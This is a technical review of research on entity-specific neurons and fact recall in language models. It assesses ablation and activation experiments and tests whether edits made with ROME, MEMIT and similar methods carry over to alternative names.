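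They used the log-probability of the right answer to measure how much the model still recalled. For a baseline, they replaced the name with a few names that the model had never seen. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −0.5 with the real name and −4.5 with unseen names, and that reversing the neuron lowers it from −0.5 to −4.0. If the scale is linear, with 0 for unseen names and 1 for normal recall, the score is (−4.0 + 4.5)/(−0.5 + 4.5), or 0.125.

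With α at −3, retention for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while retention for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996, so reversing this neuron does not damage recall in general.

Yona and colleagues conclude that the neuron is necessary for recalling facts about Obama. Multiplying its activation by −3 can't establish that, because it does much more than remove the neuron's contribution. If the normal activation is 5, removing it is a change of 5, while reversing it to −15 is a change of 20. The reversed output might push the model's state away from Obama even if the model could recall the facts without the neuron. Retention with the activation set to zero (α = 0) would be better evidence of necessity.

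The Trump control is also easy to pass, because if the neuron is nearly inactive at his name, multiplying its activation by any factor changes little. A harder test would be to reverse another neuron that is just as active at Obama's name. If that did equal damage, the effect wouldn't be specific to the top neuron.

In the same test on all 200 entities, 131 of the neurons passed, meaning that reversing them caused a substantial loss for the matching entity without making the model unstable. For people, 26 of 48 passed, and for places, 56 of 82. The neurons for Mark Twain, Muhammad Ali and George Washington all failed, so fame did not guarantee a pass.

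So did all 16 top neurons in layer 0, although the test's criteria also took account of a neuron's layer, which may have contributed. Many names in this group, such as "Washington, D.C.", "James VI and I" and "Inside Out", have uninformative endings. Their neurons may have responded to little more than the last token.

### Activating a neuron without the name

A second intervention tested whether the neuron can supply the identity of an entity that the prompt doesn't name:

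1. The researchers took a PopQA question and replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At X, they set the model's state to the average over many entities.
3. They raised the activation of one entity's neuron at the same position.
4. They checked whether the first token of a right answer was among the five most likely next tokens.

There were 262 questions for the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the ablation test. Even when the question contained the entity's real name, the model met this standard on only 109 questions, so those formed the test set.

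| State at X | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the matching neuron | 63.3% |

The matching neuron led to about 69 correct answers, compared with about two for each control. Activating several neurons instead of one made almost no difference, working for 42 of 79 entities rather than 41.

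This is the best evidence that a single neuron can cause the later layers to recall facts about an entity. The average state also contributes, because it already marks X as some kind of entity, so the neuron only has to move the state toward a particular one.

The strength of the intervention was also generous. If m is the neuron's average activation and v its activation for the entity, the researchers set it to

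$$m+\alpha\,(v-m)$$

and chose the best α for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200. With m = 1 and v = 5 (invented numbers), a factor of 1 gives the usual 5, while a factor of 200 gives 801, far outside anything the model would normally produce. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α separately for each entity may inflate the success rate. The comparison with the wrong neuron is fair only if that neuron also had its best result out of nine, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

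Scoring by the first token raises another problem, which the paper calls lexical priming. An Obama neuron might make "Michelle" more likely after almost any question because the two names often occur together. The model would then appear to recall his wife's name without having used the relation in the question. The wrong-neuron control doesn't rule this out, since there is no reason to expect Trump's neuron to make "Michelle" more likely. Asking several questions about each entity and checking that the answer changes with the relation would help.

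### The same neuron under different forms of a name

Both interventions involve an entity's usual name or no name at all. Yona and colleagues also repeated the search with the same prompts but a different form of the name, and checked which neuron ranked first. They illustrate the results with three entities.

| Entity | Forms | Top neuron | Do all forms have the same final token? |
|---|---|---|---|
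| Barack Obama | different spellings and phrasings | 10941 in layer 2 for most forms | only those that end in an intact "Obama" |
| FBI | acronym and full form | 11955 in layer 2 for both | no |
| Paris | several scripts | 231 in layer 1 | no |

An accidental match is unlikely because there are half a million neurons. No other entity among the 200 has the Obama neuron or the Paris neuron as its top neuron.

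A typo only in "Barack" leaves the final token of "Barack Obama" unchanged, so a neuron that detects "Obama" would respond as before. A typo in the surname is more informative because it usually splits the surname into unfamiliar pieces. If neuron 10941 still ranks first at the last of those pieces, the early layers must have recovered something about the name. The overall result, that the neuron ranks first for "most" forms, combines these two kinds of evidence.

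"FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are a better test. They share no words, and "Investigation" is an ordinary word that does little to identify the organization. For neuron 11955 to rank first at "Investigation", information from the earlier words must have reached that last position by layer 2. Two quite different token sequences therefore seem to activate the same neuron within the first three layers.

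Versions of "Paris" in different scripts can't share the same final token either. But the model links them as early as layer 1, so this may take little processing. Translations of a city's name occur in similar contexts, so training may have given their tokens similar input vectors, and a neuron that responds to one would then respond to the others as well. The different forms would still produce a shared response, but it would depend more on the vocabulary than on a process that identifies the city.

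Ranking first under two forms of a name also doesn't mean that the neuron responds equally strongly to both, because the score only compares neurons within one form. Neuron 10941 could have an average z of 8 for the usual spelling and 3 for a typo, and still rank first both times. Conversely, a neuron that no longer ranks first for a variant may only have dropped to second place. The neuron's activation for each form would be more useful than its rank.

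### Identity or the last word

Yona and colleagues conclude from these results that the neurons represent an entity's "canonical" identity and not a particular sequence of tokens. Their table of 200 entities gives reason to doubt this. Only three neurons in it belong to more than one entity, and in each case the two entities' names end in the same word.

| Names | Last word | Top neurons | Passed the ablation test |
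|---|---|---|---|
| Troy, Helen of Troy | same | both 17460 in layer 2 | Troy only |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | same | both 7726 in layer 1 | both |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | same | both 10473 in layer 2 | both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | same | 977 in layer 1, 10866 in layer 4 | New Mexico only |
| New York, New York City | different | 11260 and 1139 in layer 1 | New York City only |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | different | 8526 and 5588 in layer 1 | both |

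The first four rows contain every pair of names in the table that ends in the same word, and three of the four pairs share a neuron. Japan and the Empire of Japan could share one because they are two stages of one country, but the other two pairs are a city and a football club, and a city and a woman in Greek myth. Their neurons seem to respond to the word "Madrid" or "Troy", whichever entity the full name refers to.

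The last two rows also fit this reading, though less clearly. Jesus and "Jesus in Islam" concern the same figure, and "New York" often means the city, so a neuron that detects identity could reasonably have responded to both names in each pair, but the search found different neurons for each name. However, PopQA treats the names in each pair as separate entities, and "New York" can also mean the state.

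The Mexico and New Mexico results, like those for the FBI and Paris, are evidence against a neuron that detects only the last word. A neuron might instead respond to a combination of words, such as "New" plus "Mexico", much like the neurons Google DeepMind hypothesized for pairing athletes' names. Such a neuron could distinguish between names without connecting two names for the same entity.

Some of the 200 neurons may detect a word, others a combination of words, and a few, like the FBI neuron, may respond to names that have no words in common. The evidence for the last group is the weakest, because it comes from only two of the three illustrated entities.

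Names with two meanings would help show whether a neuron detects a word or a particular entity. "Georgia" is both a country and a US state, but the table lists a single neuron for it, number 12233 in layer 1, and the prompts don't specify which Georgia is meant. A researcher could put a sentence about Tbilisi before the name in one version and a sentence about Atlanta in the other. A neuron that detects the word should respond equally in both cases, while one that detects the entity should respond in only one. The same test would work for many of the film and television titles, such as "Up", "Seven" and "Friends", which are also everyday words.

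### Ablating the neuron while the question uses a variant

The clearest test of a shared route would be to reverse neuron 10941 when the question uses a variant of Obama's name. Yona and colleagues could have run this experiment but don't report it. Their ablation used the usual names, and for the variants they only repeated the neuron search.

A neuron can respond to a name variant without contributing to the answer. For instance, when the question says "FBI", neuron 11955 might be active while most of the information about the organization comes from other neurons that respond only to the acronym. The search would produce the same result as if neuron 11955 supplied that information.

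The closest thing to the missing test happened by accident. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron and both passed, so reversing that neuron damaged recall under two names. But Madrid and Atlético de Madrid passed in the same way, so reversing a neuron can evidently harm recall for two different entities whose names share a word. A loss under two names is therefore not enough to show a shared identity. A proper test would need variants with different final tokens, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and a control entity whose name ends like one of them. India's "Central Bureau of Investigation" would be a good control because its name differs from the American one by only one word.

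The test would also have to start with facts the model can recall under both forms. Otherwise, a wrong answer under the variant might be unrelated to the neuron. Nishida and colleagues' RedirectQA could supply suitable pairs if the entities are famous enough to have a neuron that passes the ablation test.

Yona and colleagues also trained a vector that, when added to the residual stream at "Obama", changed the model's answer about his wife while keeping six other facts about him as stable as possible. All the prompts in this single case used the name "Barack Obama", so this experiment doesn't test whether a changed fact carries over to another name either.

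### Weaker results in other models

The clear results come mostly from Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, in which 123 neurons passed the ablation test. In Qwen3-8B, a newer base model from the same developer, 42 entities met a stricter standard that also required a correct answer under the normal name. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in this model, so the researchers illustrated ablation with London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose this example for its clean separation, it is weak evidence about the typical neuron.

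Four models from other developers did worse. The last column in the table below gives the share of attempts in which a different spelling, acronym or script led to the same top neuron.

| Model | Neurons that passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, succeeded when activated | Same neuron under another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
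| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

For comparison, 74 of Qwen2.5-7B's 131 neurons succeeded when activated alone, by a similar standard. An activation succeeded if the answer reached at least 30% of its usual probability and clearly exceeded both controls.

In these four models, a neuron that stays the same across an entity's names is not more likely to make the model recall facts when activated. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest share of matches across name forms but one of the lowest success rates when the neurons are activated, and OLMo-7B has the opposite combination. These rates are based on only ten attempts for each type of variant, so the order of the models could easily change. Still, they are a reason not to treat a matching neuron as evidence that the model retrieves facts the same way under each name.

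OLMo's neurons were also less selective. Reversing one of them lowered recall for the control entity as well as the target. In all four models, the top neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers than in Qwen2.5-7B, so such neurons are not always concentrated in layers 0 to 5.

The cause of these differences is unknown. Yona and colleagues suggest that the composition of Qwen's training text may be partly responsible. Another possibility is that the other models spread an entity's identity over many neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that the older idea of a few neurons storing each fact is too rigid.

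Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the method worked best for a selected group of entities. They were among the most popular in a single dataset and covered a narrow range of relations, yet 69 of the 200 had no neuron that passed the ablation test. The names that cause the most trouble in factual questions, such as rare surnames, pen names and obscure initialisms, belong mostly to people and organizations far less famous than Obama or the FBI. A model trained on only a few pages about a minor baseball player may have no single neuron for him under any spelling.

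## Changing a fact under one name and asking under another

*Model editing* changes a fact a trained model has learned, usually by altering a small number of its weights. If editing a fact about "Prince" also changes the answer for "Prince Rogers Nelson", the musician's full name, the model may recall the fact through the same mechanism for both names. Several editing studies included this test, which the neuron experiments did not.

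Their results vary widely. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to facts about popular entities with several editing methods. The model gave the new answer under other names only 13.1% of the time after edits with MEMIT, but every time after edits with AlphaEdit. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same text split into different tokens. It found that 38.6% of alternative tokenizations still led to the original answer after an edit or after unlearning, which aims to remove a fact altogether.

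Whether an edit carries over to another name depends partly on how the editing method works, so the failures alone don't establish that the model uses separate routes for the two names.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their account of recall, in which MLPs in the middle layers turn a representation of the subject into facts about it. ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in one of these MLPs. W multiplies the activations of the MLP's neurons, called the *key* k, to produce the MLP's output, the *value* Wk.

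Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, use the example of moving Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. ROME would do this in three steps:

1. It runs "Slovenia" through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the final name token. The average is k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that makes "Antarctica" the likely answer but hardly changes how the model continues "Slovenia is a".
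3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The solution to the third step is

$$\hat{W}=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It describes how large the keys' coordinates usually are and which of them tend to be large together.

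Now suppose that a question uses "Republic of Slovenia", which has the key k' at its final token. Multiplying the new matrix by k' gives

$$\hat{W}k'=Wk'+(v_*-Wk_*)\,r,\qquad r=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The other name therefore receives the same change as the original one, multiplied by r. For example, suppose that "Europe" leads "Antarctica" by 5 points under both names on the scale the model uses to score possible answers, and that the edit shifts the balance by 8 points. If the later layers pass the change on proportionally, the result under "Republic of Slovenia" depends on r as follows:

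| r | Shift toward "Antarctica" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Antarctica, by 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | Europe, by 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Europe, by 5 |

When r is 1, the edit affects both names equally. When r is 0, it has no effect on the second name, as expected if the names had separate routes through this layer. When r is 0.5, the outcome depends on the original answer's lead, which can differ between facts. If "Europe" had led by only 3 points, a shift of 4 would have been enough to change the answer. Some edited facts could therefore carry over to an alias while others didn't, which would look like separate routes even though the keys partly overlap.

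Stronger edits also carry over more easily to another name. Doubling the shift to 16 points would change the answer at r = 0.5, but it would also double the effect on every other name whose key overlaps with k*. Yan and colleagues warn that such large changes can destabilize what the model has learned.

When ROME edits two facts about Slovenia under that name, both edits use nearly the same key, so the second can overwrite the first. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) studies this interference between edits to one subject. Researchers could also use the interference to test whether two names have similar keys. If an edit under "Republic of Slovenia" erased an earlier edit under "Slovenia", their keys would have to overlap strongly.

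### Similar keys with little overlap

C<sup>−1</sup> gives less weight to directions in which keys are usually large and more to directions in which they are usually small, so r can be very different from ordinary similarity. This weighting protects other facts, but it can also make an edit sensitive to tiny differences.

In a made-up example, keys have two coordinates and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The edit uses k* = (10, 1).

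| Key of the other name | Cosine similarity to k* | r |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0 |

Both keys point in almost the same direction as k*, but the edit carries over at half strength to one and not at all to the other. Swapping the edited and tested keys also changes the result. If we edit the fact under (10, 0) and ask about it under (10, 1), r is 1 instead of 0.5. A change could therefore carry over from an alias to the usual name but not the other way, even if the model processes both names the same way.

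Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even when the name stayed the same. They edited several facts about each subject using plain statements, then asked about them in questions and instructions. Keys for the same name across these forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, against about 0.04 for different subjects, but the model still often failed to give the new answers. Changing the form of the prompt moved the edited layer's output by 26.1 units on average, while the output could move only 23.3 units before the new answers were lost. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, the output moved by only 17.4 units.

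Edits to a single fact had a much larger tolerance, 92.9 units, so this problem should be less serious in tests that change one fact at a time.

### Overlap between forms of a name

Yan and colleagues measured the overlap for altered names in LLaMA-2. Their measure is a normalized version of k*<sup>⊤</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k' and, like r, equals 1 for the original key. For 100 examples, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the subject's name in ten ways. They also shuffled the name's tokens and, in a separate test, added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt.

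Rephrasing or shuffling the name generally reduced the overlap to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. With the unrelated text, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, although the name and its tokens were unchanged. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model treats two names as different entities. The rephrased names generally had less overlap than the original names in long texts, so the form of the name seems to matter too. LLaMA-2 also may not associate some of the rephrased names with the subject.

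The edit to Slovenia often failed under "Republic of Slovenia", even though both names end in the same word, so a shared final token is evidently not enough for an edit to carry over. Keys can also overlap without a shared final token, as Yan and colleagues found for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.04 for different subjects doesn't rule out such pairs, because it is an average of ordinary cosine similarities. An edit about Jordan could partly affect Bryant, so researchers should compare any effect on an alias with the effect on similar people.

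Yan and colleagues then trained an added module that gives different forms of an edited name similar keys. The module raised the success rate on altered prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that mismatched keys caused many of the failures, but it doesn't show that the model already linked the names, because the module could have learned the link during training.

### The first tests with aliases

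Two 2023 studies tested edits under aliases and reached opposite results. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether a model also updates facts that depend on an edited one. One of its six criteria is *subject aliasing*. For example, after an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the model should also name him as a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson.

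The aliases came from Wikidata. The edits covered 2,000 recently added facts, with an average of 1.8 alias questions per edit; 1,000 facts about randomly chosen entities, with an average of 1.3; and 1,000 facts about popular entities, with an average of 4.7. Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, which have between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They used ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once; and MEND, which trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes.

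An edit counted only if it had worked under the usual name, and a test question counted only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. The second rule is important for aliases because it excludes names under which the model could not already recall the fact. Aliasing accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting, while the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across all six criteria.

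Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, also replaced the subject with an alias or synonym after an edit. ROME scored 37.4% on GPT-J and 44.6% on GPT-NeoX, whereas it scored at least 86.8% with the same models on RippleEdits. Yao and colleagues don't mention, in describing their test, whether they checked that the model already knew the fact under the alias. If they didn't, that could explain much of the gap. Scoring on RippleEdits was also lenient, since the right answer could appear anywhere in the 20 tokens the model wrote.

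Yao and colleagues separately measured how often answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after an edit, using the CounterFact and ZsRE datasets. Comparing these results with the alias scores reveals another problem. All the figures are for GPT-J.

| Method | What it does | New answer under an alias | Unrelated answers unchanged, CounterFact | Unrelated answers unchanged, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
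| T-Patcher | adds a neuron to the last layer | 96.7% | 8.4% | 96.2% |
| IKE | puts the new fact in the prompt | 88.8% | 35.6% | 59.2% |
| FT-L | retrains the layer that ROME would edit | 73.0% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| MEND | calculates weight changes with a trained network | 42.5% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| ROME | rewrites one key in one layer | 37.4% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| MEMIT | spreads the change over several layers | 27.7% | 97.2% | 99.6% |
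| SERAC | keeps edits in a separate memory | 17.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

On CounterFact, the three methods that did best under aliases also changed most of the unrelated answers. Their alias scores may be weak evidence that the model links the names, because an edit that changes nearly every answer will also change the answer for an alias. T-Patcher was an exception on ZsRE, leaving unrelated answers mostly intact.

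We can learn even less from SERAC's low score about how the model gets from each name to the fact, because SERAC doesn't alter the model. A separate classifier decides whether a question concerns a stored edit, and if it fails to match the alias to the edit, the original model answers as before.

### Edits that carry over for another reason

RippleEdits leaves tests of unrelated subjects to other benchmarks, so its high aliasing scores are open to the same doubt. A faulty edit that made the model name Nicholas Carminowe as everyone's sibling would pass the aliasing test. ROME and MEMIT left more than 93% of unrelated answers unchanged in Yao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, so this fault probably isn't the main explanation there. But the edits did disturb other facts about the same subject. GPT-2 answered all the questions about such facts correctly before editing, but only 37.6% after ROME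 edits and 39.1% after MEMIT edits.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues more broadly that editing methods may succeed through shortcuts that have little to do with meaning, because, like adversarial attacks, they look for the smallest change that produces the desired output. An alias that triggered the same shortcut would produce the new answer even if the model did not connect the alias to the entity.

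An alias that ends in the same word as the usual name may have a similar key for that reason alone, which adds another possible explanation. Cohen and colleagues don't report these aliases separately. As with the neurons, a different entity whose name ends the same way would be a useful control. An edit about Madrid should affect a true alias of the city much more than it affects Atlético de Madrid.

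No published study appears to have edited a fact under the correct spelling of a name and then asked about it under a misspelling.

### Edits that fail although the names may share a route

*SAKE* (2025) reports a subject-aliasing score of 52.0% for ROME, between the two results from 2023. The alias scores in *SUIT* differ even more, but MEMIT's 13.1% probably reflects general damage to the model. MEMIT also scored only 7.4% on a test of whether the model kept other correct answers to the edited question, such as a person's existing siblings after an edit adds a new one. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect existing knowledge, scored 100% on both tests. If aliases had completely separate routes, AlphaEdit should have failed on them too, unless its edits also spread to unrelated subjects.

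The comparison is inexact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that RippleEdits scores include only edits that pass an initial check, so each method's average may come from a different set of facts. In the paper's tests, the number of edits that passed ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100.

An edit can also miss the token from which the model recalls the fact. ROME always takes its key from the final name token, but Meng and colleagues found names for which an earlier token mattered more. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive lookup happened at "Windows", and its recall that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo didn't depend on "Electric". If an edit at "Player" changed the model's answer for the full name, the model might still recall Microsoft from "Windows" when given a shorter name such as "Windows Player", as it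 did for the full name before the edit.
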